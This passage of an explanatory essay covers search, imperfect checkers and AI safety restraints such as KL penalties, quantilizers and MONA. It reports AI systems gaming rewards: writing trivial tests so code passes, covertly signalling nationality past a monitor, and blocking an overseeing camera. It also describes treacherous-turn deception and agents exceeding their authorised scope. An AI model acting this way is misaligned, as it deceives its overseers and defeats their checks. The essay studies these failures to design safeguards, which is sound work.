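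The table gives the attackers' win rates. Two of these rates, the December 2023 result at 65,536 simulations and the 4% in the last row, come from the project's web pages, *Beyond the Board* and *Iterated adversarial training*.

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, undefended | cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
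| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic, retrained | 100,000 | 18% |
| December 2023, same defence | new cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, same defence | new cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023, same defence | "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, same defence | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine-round arms race | attacker from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
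| After nine-round arms race | newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| After nine-round arms race | newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |

More search helped KataGo defend itself in every case where the table allows a comparison. But ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware, and the undefended KataGo still lost most of its games at that setting. Extra simulations mostly rely on the same mistaken network, so they help only when they extend far enough ahead to reach the capture.

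Each defence worked well against the attacks that KataGo had trained on. After the arms race, for example, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to those attackers. But it failed against variations that look trivial to a person, such as a different arrangement of stones inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may rarely reach positions that expose a shared blind spot. KataGo had been tested in an enormous number of games, but an attacker trained with a fraction of its computation still found positions outside the range those games covered.

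Later work has tried to make such failures easier to find. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses a quality-diversity search to collect varied situations in which a trained agent plays badly, without training an attacker.

### Checkers that make no mistakes

If a checker is exact and checks the right goal, a search has no errors to exploit. With no error in any score, the optimizer's curse disappears, and more search can only improve the result or leave it unchanged. An exact check is also equally conclusive however unlikely the candidate was. The algebraic check on a matrix multiplication method is as conclusive for one that resembles nothing in the literature as it is for Strassen's. The same is true of Lean's check on a proof, and of a test that runs a three-number sorting routine on every possible ordering.

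But testing every ordering soon becomes impractical as the list gets longer. Ten different numbers have about 3.6 million orderings, and 20 have about 2.4 billion billion. For lists that long, an engineer has to prove that the routine works or rely on a sample of tests, which can pass a faulty routine.

How much we can trust a passed test depends on how rare correct answers are. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and one in a million incorrect ones. A search draws programs at random and returns the first one that passes.

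| Share of programs that are correct | Chance that a program that passes is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 50% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% |

Every row uses the same tests. These tests appear very reliable on easy problems, which weak searches can solve, so engineers come to trust them. A stronger search can attempt problems whose solutions are much rarer, and most of the candidates that pass the tests on those problems are wrong. With an exact checker, the right-hand column would be 100% in every row.

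### What an exact check leaves out

A checker guarantees only the property that somebody wrote down. Requiring a formal proof that the output is in order would not have caught the evolved sorting program that returned an empty list, because an empty list is in order and Lean would correctly accept a proof of that. The goal also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input. The mismatched Navier–Stokes certificate raised the related difficulty that readers have to confirm that a formal statement means what its authors claim.

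Gao and colleagues point out the same gap for human feedback. An evaluator could reproduce people's judgements perfectly and still mislead a search if those judgements don't match what people want. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. An evaluator that matched people's judgements perfectly would not have fixed this, because the people giving the feedback were fooled too.

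A check also doesn't cover side effects unless someone adds them. A proof that a routine sorts correctly does not cover how much memory it uses, or whether its running time reveals private data to another program on the same machine. An algebraic identity guarantees the right answer in exact arithmetic, but computers usually round numbers, and two algebraically equal methods can accumulate very different rounding errors. Engineers can check many of these properties too, once someone has thought of them.

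Physical designs are even harder to check, because a checker can only work on a description of the device. A proof about the wiring diagram of Thompson's chip would have missed the cells that affected the output even though no path connected them to it.

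## Whether capable agents will act in untested conditions, and how search can be restrained

An agent that sends emails, runs code or trades shares can affect far more than any exact checker covers. Some AI safety researchers argue that as agents become more capable, they will increasingly act in ways their designers didn't imagine or test. This argument combines claims about search with claims about the agent's goals, and the two kinds of claim rest on different evidence.

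### The argument, premise by premise

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the argument on Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment. It is spread over several entries. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. A more capable agent considers more options.
2. The option that scores highest on its goal is therefore more often one that its designers did not imagine.
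3. The goal differs from what the designers want, so the unimagined option may be harmful.
4. Weaker versions of the agent could not find that option or carry it out, so tests on them did not reveal it.

Premises 1 and 2 concern novelty, and Premise 3 concerns goals. The first two could hold for an agent with perfect goals, whose surprises would all be welcome, and the third could hold for an agent that never did anything new. Premise 4 involves both novelty and goals.

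*Unforeseen maximum* gives a real example of a designer missing an option. At a conference in 2009, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much better it gets at compressing its sensory data. He expected this goal to motivate science and art. In the question session, Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better by building devices that encrypt long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key, since each key would suddenly make a mass of data compressible. *Unforeseen maximum* suggests that people overlook such options because they search for plans that are normal and appealing. Yudkowsky's reply shows that other people can sometimes foresee an option the designer missed.

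Arbital's *Context disaster* adds the comparison between weak and strong versions. Let $U$ be the agent's goal and $V$ what people actually value, with zero as the value of never running the agent. Let $\Pi_1$ be the plans open to the weak version and $\Pi_2$ the larger set open to the strong one. In simplified form, the failure is

$$V\Big(\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_1}U(\pi)\Big)>0,\qquad V\Big(\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi_2}U(\pi)\Big)<0.$$

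In the entry's deliberately crude example, programmers build an AI to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can only do this by performing its tasks well. Later it can give people heroin, which scores highest under the same goal.

Arbital distinguishes this from a "treacherous turn", in which the agent already knows that its goal differs from its designers' and behaves well until they can no longer stop it. A treacherous turn doesn't require an unfamiliar strategy, since pretending to be trustworthy is a well-known one. The turn depends on the agent's goals and on how well it understands the people testing it.

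### How strong the premises are

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but an agent's options can grow without any extra search. For example, giving an agent a bank account might widen its options more than a tenfold increase in computing power would.

Premise 2 is less secure, because a wider search can lead back to familiar answers, as AlphaZero's did with chess openings. Unpredictability also doesn't require a powerful search, since the attacker that beat KataGo lost to amateurs. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* suggests that this can happen when an AI searches a part of the space that people handle badly.

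Premise 4 is the strongest of the four, because it requires only a difference in search power. Suppose one in a million plans an agent generates is harmful but scores higher than all the others. A weak version of the agent that compares 100 plans per task finds such a plan about once in 10,000 tasks, so a thousand tests have only a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A version that compares a million plans per task finds such a plan in 63% of tasks.

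However, two or three tests of the strong version would probably reveal it too. The example therefore supports testing an agent at the strength at which people will use it. The philosopher John Danaher made a similar point, which he calls the safety test objection, that rigorous tests in a constrained environment should show whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. Arbital replies that such tests are like draws from one barrel, which give no statistical guarantee about draws from another. The constrained environment is a different barrel because it removes options that the agent will have later.

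Danaher also worried that if an AI might be pretending, no evidence could ever count in its favour. Yudkowsky answers that some evidence can't distinguish an AI that is pretending from one that isn't. If someone might be planning to steal ten billion dollars from you tomorrow, you learn almost nothing from their willingness to hand over five-dollar bills today, because an honest person and a con man would both do it. Records of the agent's reasoning might be better evidence, if it had no chance to learn to disguise them. Measurements of novelty can't settle this part of the dispute, because it is about deception.

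### Strategies that people could not recognise

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that people could not recognise some agents' best strategies even after seeing them. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of a person in the tenth century, who could understand the problem of cooling a house and might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. The same person could study the blueprint of a twentieth-century air conditioner and see no reason to expect it to work, because the design relies on facts about pressure, temperature and electricity that nobody knew yet.

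The entry argues that people know little about some domains, such as human psychology, and that each century has found solutions earlier ones could not have assessed. But it says chemistry is well enough understood that no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. It also accepts that the claim can't hold everywhere, because anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

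The air conditioner example shows that an agent with much better knowledge of the world could baffle us, but it is weaker evidence about search. People got from diverted streams to compressors through centuries of experiments, which changed what they could predict about a design, rather than by comparing more designs. The example doesn't show that extra computation alone would supply that knowledge.

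### The dispute over how far an optimiser can roam

Leong (2024), in *Does reducing the amount of RL for a given capability level make AI safer?*, asked readers of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk, whether developers should avoid reinforcement learning where they can. Reinforcement learning is suspect because it reinforces whatever succeeds, including methods that nobody wanted. The most useful replies came from porby, a pseudonymous contributor, and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety.

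Porby argued that the label "reinforcement learning" matters much less than how much room the optimiser has. Suppose a two-legged robot is trained in simulation to climb a mountain 15 kilometres away. If it is rewarded only at the summit, any way of getting there counts, including exploiting a physics error to launch itself across the map. If the training rewards every well-placed step, the robot will probably end up walking. But with only the distant reward, the robot would almost never reach the summit by chance, so it would have nothing to learn from. In practice, porby concluded, successful training always relies on a lot of structure, which limits where the search can go.

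Byrnes agreed about both extremes but argued that a system between them can have enough structure to work and still find solutions very different from anything its programmers imagined. His example was MuZero, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of a game. Nobody could read its source code and predict anything about its chess strategies except that they will probably win. He also doubted that anyone could have studied the human brain and predicted that a civilisation of humans would invent nuclear weapons.

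Porby did not dispute this, but replied that using an optimiser safely requires understanding its scope, which is different from predicting its strategies. We can't predict which moves MuZero will play, but we can be confident that training on chess won't turn it into a general superintelligence with plans for the world. Porby also accepted that improved versions in more general environments would be more worrying.

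They turned out to disagree about less than it first seemed. Both accept that a search can be useful and surprising at once. They still disagree about whether anyone can limit the scope of a system that learns an open-ended model of the world and of itself. The rules of chess provide most of the limits on MuZero. An agent with internet access is limited instead by permissions and security barriers, whose effectiveness depends on how well people set them up.

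Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised a drawback of any restraint. Without reinforcement learning, developers might need a much smarter model to do the same amount of useful work, and that model could be more dangerous in other ways. He would cut back mainly on training that rewards clever strategies people don't understand, because he thinks AI can do most useful work without them.

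### From games to the world

A Go program can calculate exactly how a move changes the board, and it can play millions of practice games quickly. An agent that runs a business or a laboratory has no complete list of possible actions and no accurate simulator. It has to predict the results of its actions with a model learned from experience, and that model will usually be least accurate in the situations where the agent has the least experience.

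Suppose the model correctly predicts the effect of a familiar action 99% of the time and that of an unfamiliar one 90% of the time. A plan of ten familiar steps then goes entirely as predicted about 90% of the time, and a plan of ten unfamiliar steps about 35%. The optimizer's curse also applies, so a search may be unable to distinguish an excellent unfamiliar plan from a bad one whose value the model overestimates.

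People watching an agent may not be able to tell whether its strategy is good either. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper about keeping agents' strategies understandable, that AlphaGo's move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. Where the reward might be wrong, a strategy that people can't understand could be a discovery or a bad strategy that has reached conditions where the reward no longer measures what people want.

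Poor prediction makes it harder for a search to find strange strategies that work, so an agent that allows for its own uncertainty may prefer familiar methods. But an agent that ignores that uncertainty will choose some strange strategies that fail. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence that more search will find brilliant, surprising strategies in the real world, and it doesn't rule out dangerous ones.

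The real world also lacks the boundaries of a game. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't foresee a chess program's moves but knows that the program won't upset the board. The novice can be confident of this because the program has no hands. In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which agents clearly acted outside their authorised scope, though according to public accounts these mostly involved familiar kinds of computer intrusion.

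### Agents can experiment, simulate and learn

But a capable agent need not rely on a poor model, because it can try an action on a small scale and see what happens. The six-legged robot that tested different gaits after it was damaged did this, and Thompson's search tested every circuit on a real chip. An experiment turns an untested condition into a tested one, so an agent that experiments well might take more unfamiliar actions at less risk each.

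Trials work best when failures are frequent, minor and reversible. To show with 95% confidence that an action causes a disaster less than once in 1,000 uses, an agent needs about 3,000 trials without a disaster. It can easily run that many trials of a change to a web page, but it cannot do so for a change to a national power grid. A small trial can also miss effects that appear only at full scale. A share's price barely moves when one fund sells, but it may collapse when a thousand funds using the same program sell together.

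Simulation avoids the damage but moves the problem into the simulator, as the evolved aircraft brakes showed. Learning improves the agent's predictions but also changes the agent. Sheth and colleagues point out that tests of an evolving system go out of date because the system in use is no longer the one that passed them.

None of these replies addresses the premise about goals. Better predictions make an agent more effective at pursuing its goal, so an agent with a harmful goal would use its experiments to pursue that goal more reliably. An agent will limit itself to safe experiments only if its goal or its permissions require it.

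### Penalising distance from a trusted policy

One way to restrain a search is to start with a policy that people trust, such as a model of human behaviour, and penalise departures from it. *Unforeseen maximum* recommends the same general approach: drawing conservative boundaries around approved plans rather than searching everything except a list of forbidden ones. If designers forbid one bad plan, the next best plan is often very similar.

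A KL penalty applies the idea gradually. If $\pi_0$ is the trusted policy and $r$ the evaluator's score, the search chooses a policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$. AlphaGo's search behaves as though it pays a similar penalty that fades as the search goes on, but here designers can hold the penalty fixed.

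Suppose the trusted policy takes some action once in 10,000 times, and the evaluator scores that action 1 and everything else 0. The new policy takes the action about 1.5% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$ and 69% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. Because halving the penalty can make a rare action the usual choice, designers have to set it carefully. The penalty is the same whether the high score reflects a discovery or a mistake by the evaluator, and designers have to set it without knowing which.

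The penalty's other weakness is that it limits an average, so a small total divergence can still allow a large increase in the probability of a rare catastrophe. For example, a policy could raise the probability of a disastrous action from one in a million to one in a hundred while adding only about 0.08 nats of divergence. Farquhar and colleagues expect regularisation, the family of methods that includes KL penalties, to help with reward hacking in the short term, alongside repairs to the reward. They do not expect it to be enough once people can no longer detect the hacks.

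### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a restraint that limits every action separately. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces her proposal with the example of an agent that trades stocks to make money and whose goal gives no weight to avoiding a market crash. If it maximises profit, it will cause a crash whenever that is the most profitable option.

Taylor's quantilizer works in three steps:

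1. Take a trusted distribution of actions, such as the trading plans that human professionals would propose.
2. Rank the actions by the evaluator's score and keep the top fraction $q$ of the distribution.
3. Choose at random from that fraction, in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

An action that survives the cut becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and the rest become impossible. So if $p$ is the trusted distribution, $p_q$ the quantilizer's and $c(a)\ge 0$ the harm done by action $a$, then

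$$\sum_a p_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a p(a)\,c(a).$$

Nobody has to know which actions are harmful for this to hold, and the evaluator can be wrong about all of them.

Suppose that one in a million of the professionals' plans would cause a crash costing $10 billion, so the expected harm is $10,000 per plan. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% of these plans would cause a crash at most once in 10,000 plans, which raises the expected harm to at most $1 million per plan. A maximiser might cause a crash every time. But $1 million per plan is still too much if the typical profit is $50,000, so the guarantee is useful only when the trusted distribution is safe enough that a hundredfold increase in expected harm would be acceptable.

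The next table shows how much the restraint reduces plan quality if the true quality of plans is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the evaluator ranks them correctly.

| Fraction sampled | Average quality | Expected harm multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.75 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 3.37 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 10,000 |

Each extra step multiplies the possible harm by ten but adds less quality than the step before, which favours a fairly mild search. Best-of-n has the same kind of cap on harm, with n in place of $1/q$, and the best of 100 samples has an average quality of 2.51. Developers who use small values of n therefore already have something close to Taylor's guarantee, provided the original model is trustworthy.

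*When to use quantilization* explains that the original theorems assume anything the evaluator overlooks can only make an action worse than its score. The intuition for relying on demonstrations is that teachers may forget to penalise some failures, but should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. If overlooked effects can also be very good, a bound on harm does not account for those benefits.

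Long tasks are a bigger problem. If an agent makes ten decisions in a row and samples from the top half each time, a harmful sequence can become $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely. With 100 decisions, it can become about $10^{30}$ times as likely. The designer can avoid this by applying the quantilizer once to whole plans, but then needs a trusted distribution over those plans. The proof also doesn't cover harms that arise because many copies of an agent do the same thing at once, unless the trusted distribution includes that situation.

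### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues take a different approach, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with the rewards that follow it, so an agent can learn a move whose benefit appears much later and which no observer understands at the time. MONA trains each action only on

$$r^I+r^A,$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to judge the action without seeing what it leads to. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only plans whose steps look worthwhile in advance.

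MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where several actions together earn a high reward for behaviour that the designers would not want. Its developers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments. In the main experiments with language models, they gave both methods the same rewards.

**Writing tests and code.** A language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded for passing them. It was also rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its measured reward was higher than that of the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

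**Loan decisions.** A model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances more favourably than those of an otherwise identical English applicant. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

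In a grid world, an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode once it saw a box go in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's predictions, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task at all, but in some settings it still behaved as intended and did not block the camera.

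The protection failed in a further experiment on the loan task. The team replaced the overseer's prediction with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision, and the trained model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy. Approval that depends on outcomes can therefore bring the hack back, even when each action is trained on its own.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but the hacks were simple, the researchers understood them, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. The results don't show that an overseer could judge the steps of an agent much more capable than any person. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as a program that contains the expected test answers, and it leaves the agent with an incentive to make its actions look better than they are. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised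 against using it on the systems of the time, whose risks they considered limited.

### How much useful novelty the restraints give up

In MONA's coding task, the restrained agent did better work, so it lost nothing useful by avoiding the hack. Restraint becomes a disadvantage when the best action is one people would not approve. Farquhar and colleagues say that move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA, because its merit surprised human experts.

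AlphaGo's model of human play gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If an action is that rare under the trusted distribution, an agent with a KL penalty chooses it about half the time when its score beats every alternative's by about $9.2\beta$. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% chooses it at most 1% of the time, however good it is. To choose it every time, the quantilizer would have to sample from the top 0.01%, which could cause up to 10,000 times the expected harm of sampling from the trusted distribution.

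MONA restricts strategies that people can't evaluate, whereas KL penalties and quantilizers restrict unusual ones. Many useful discoveries are unusual but easy to check. An overseer could approve AlphaDev's shortcut for sorting three numbers, for example, but would struggle to evaluate the 262-move chess win.

Better overseers would approve more of an agent's actions. The agent could explain an action before the overseer judges it, although it could also argue persuasively for a bad one. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval could even come from a prediction market or an entire research project. A tenth-century overseer would have rejected the air conditioner, but one who could first commission experiments on pressure and temperature might eventually have approved it. Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems can't have safety, speed and novelty all at once, and research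 of this kind would give up speed to keep the other two. They don't measure how much speed would be lost, and a company racing its competitors may not be willing to wait.
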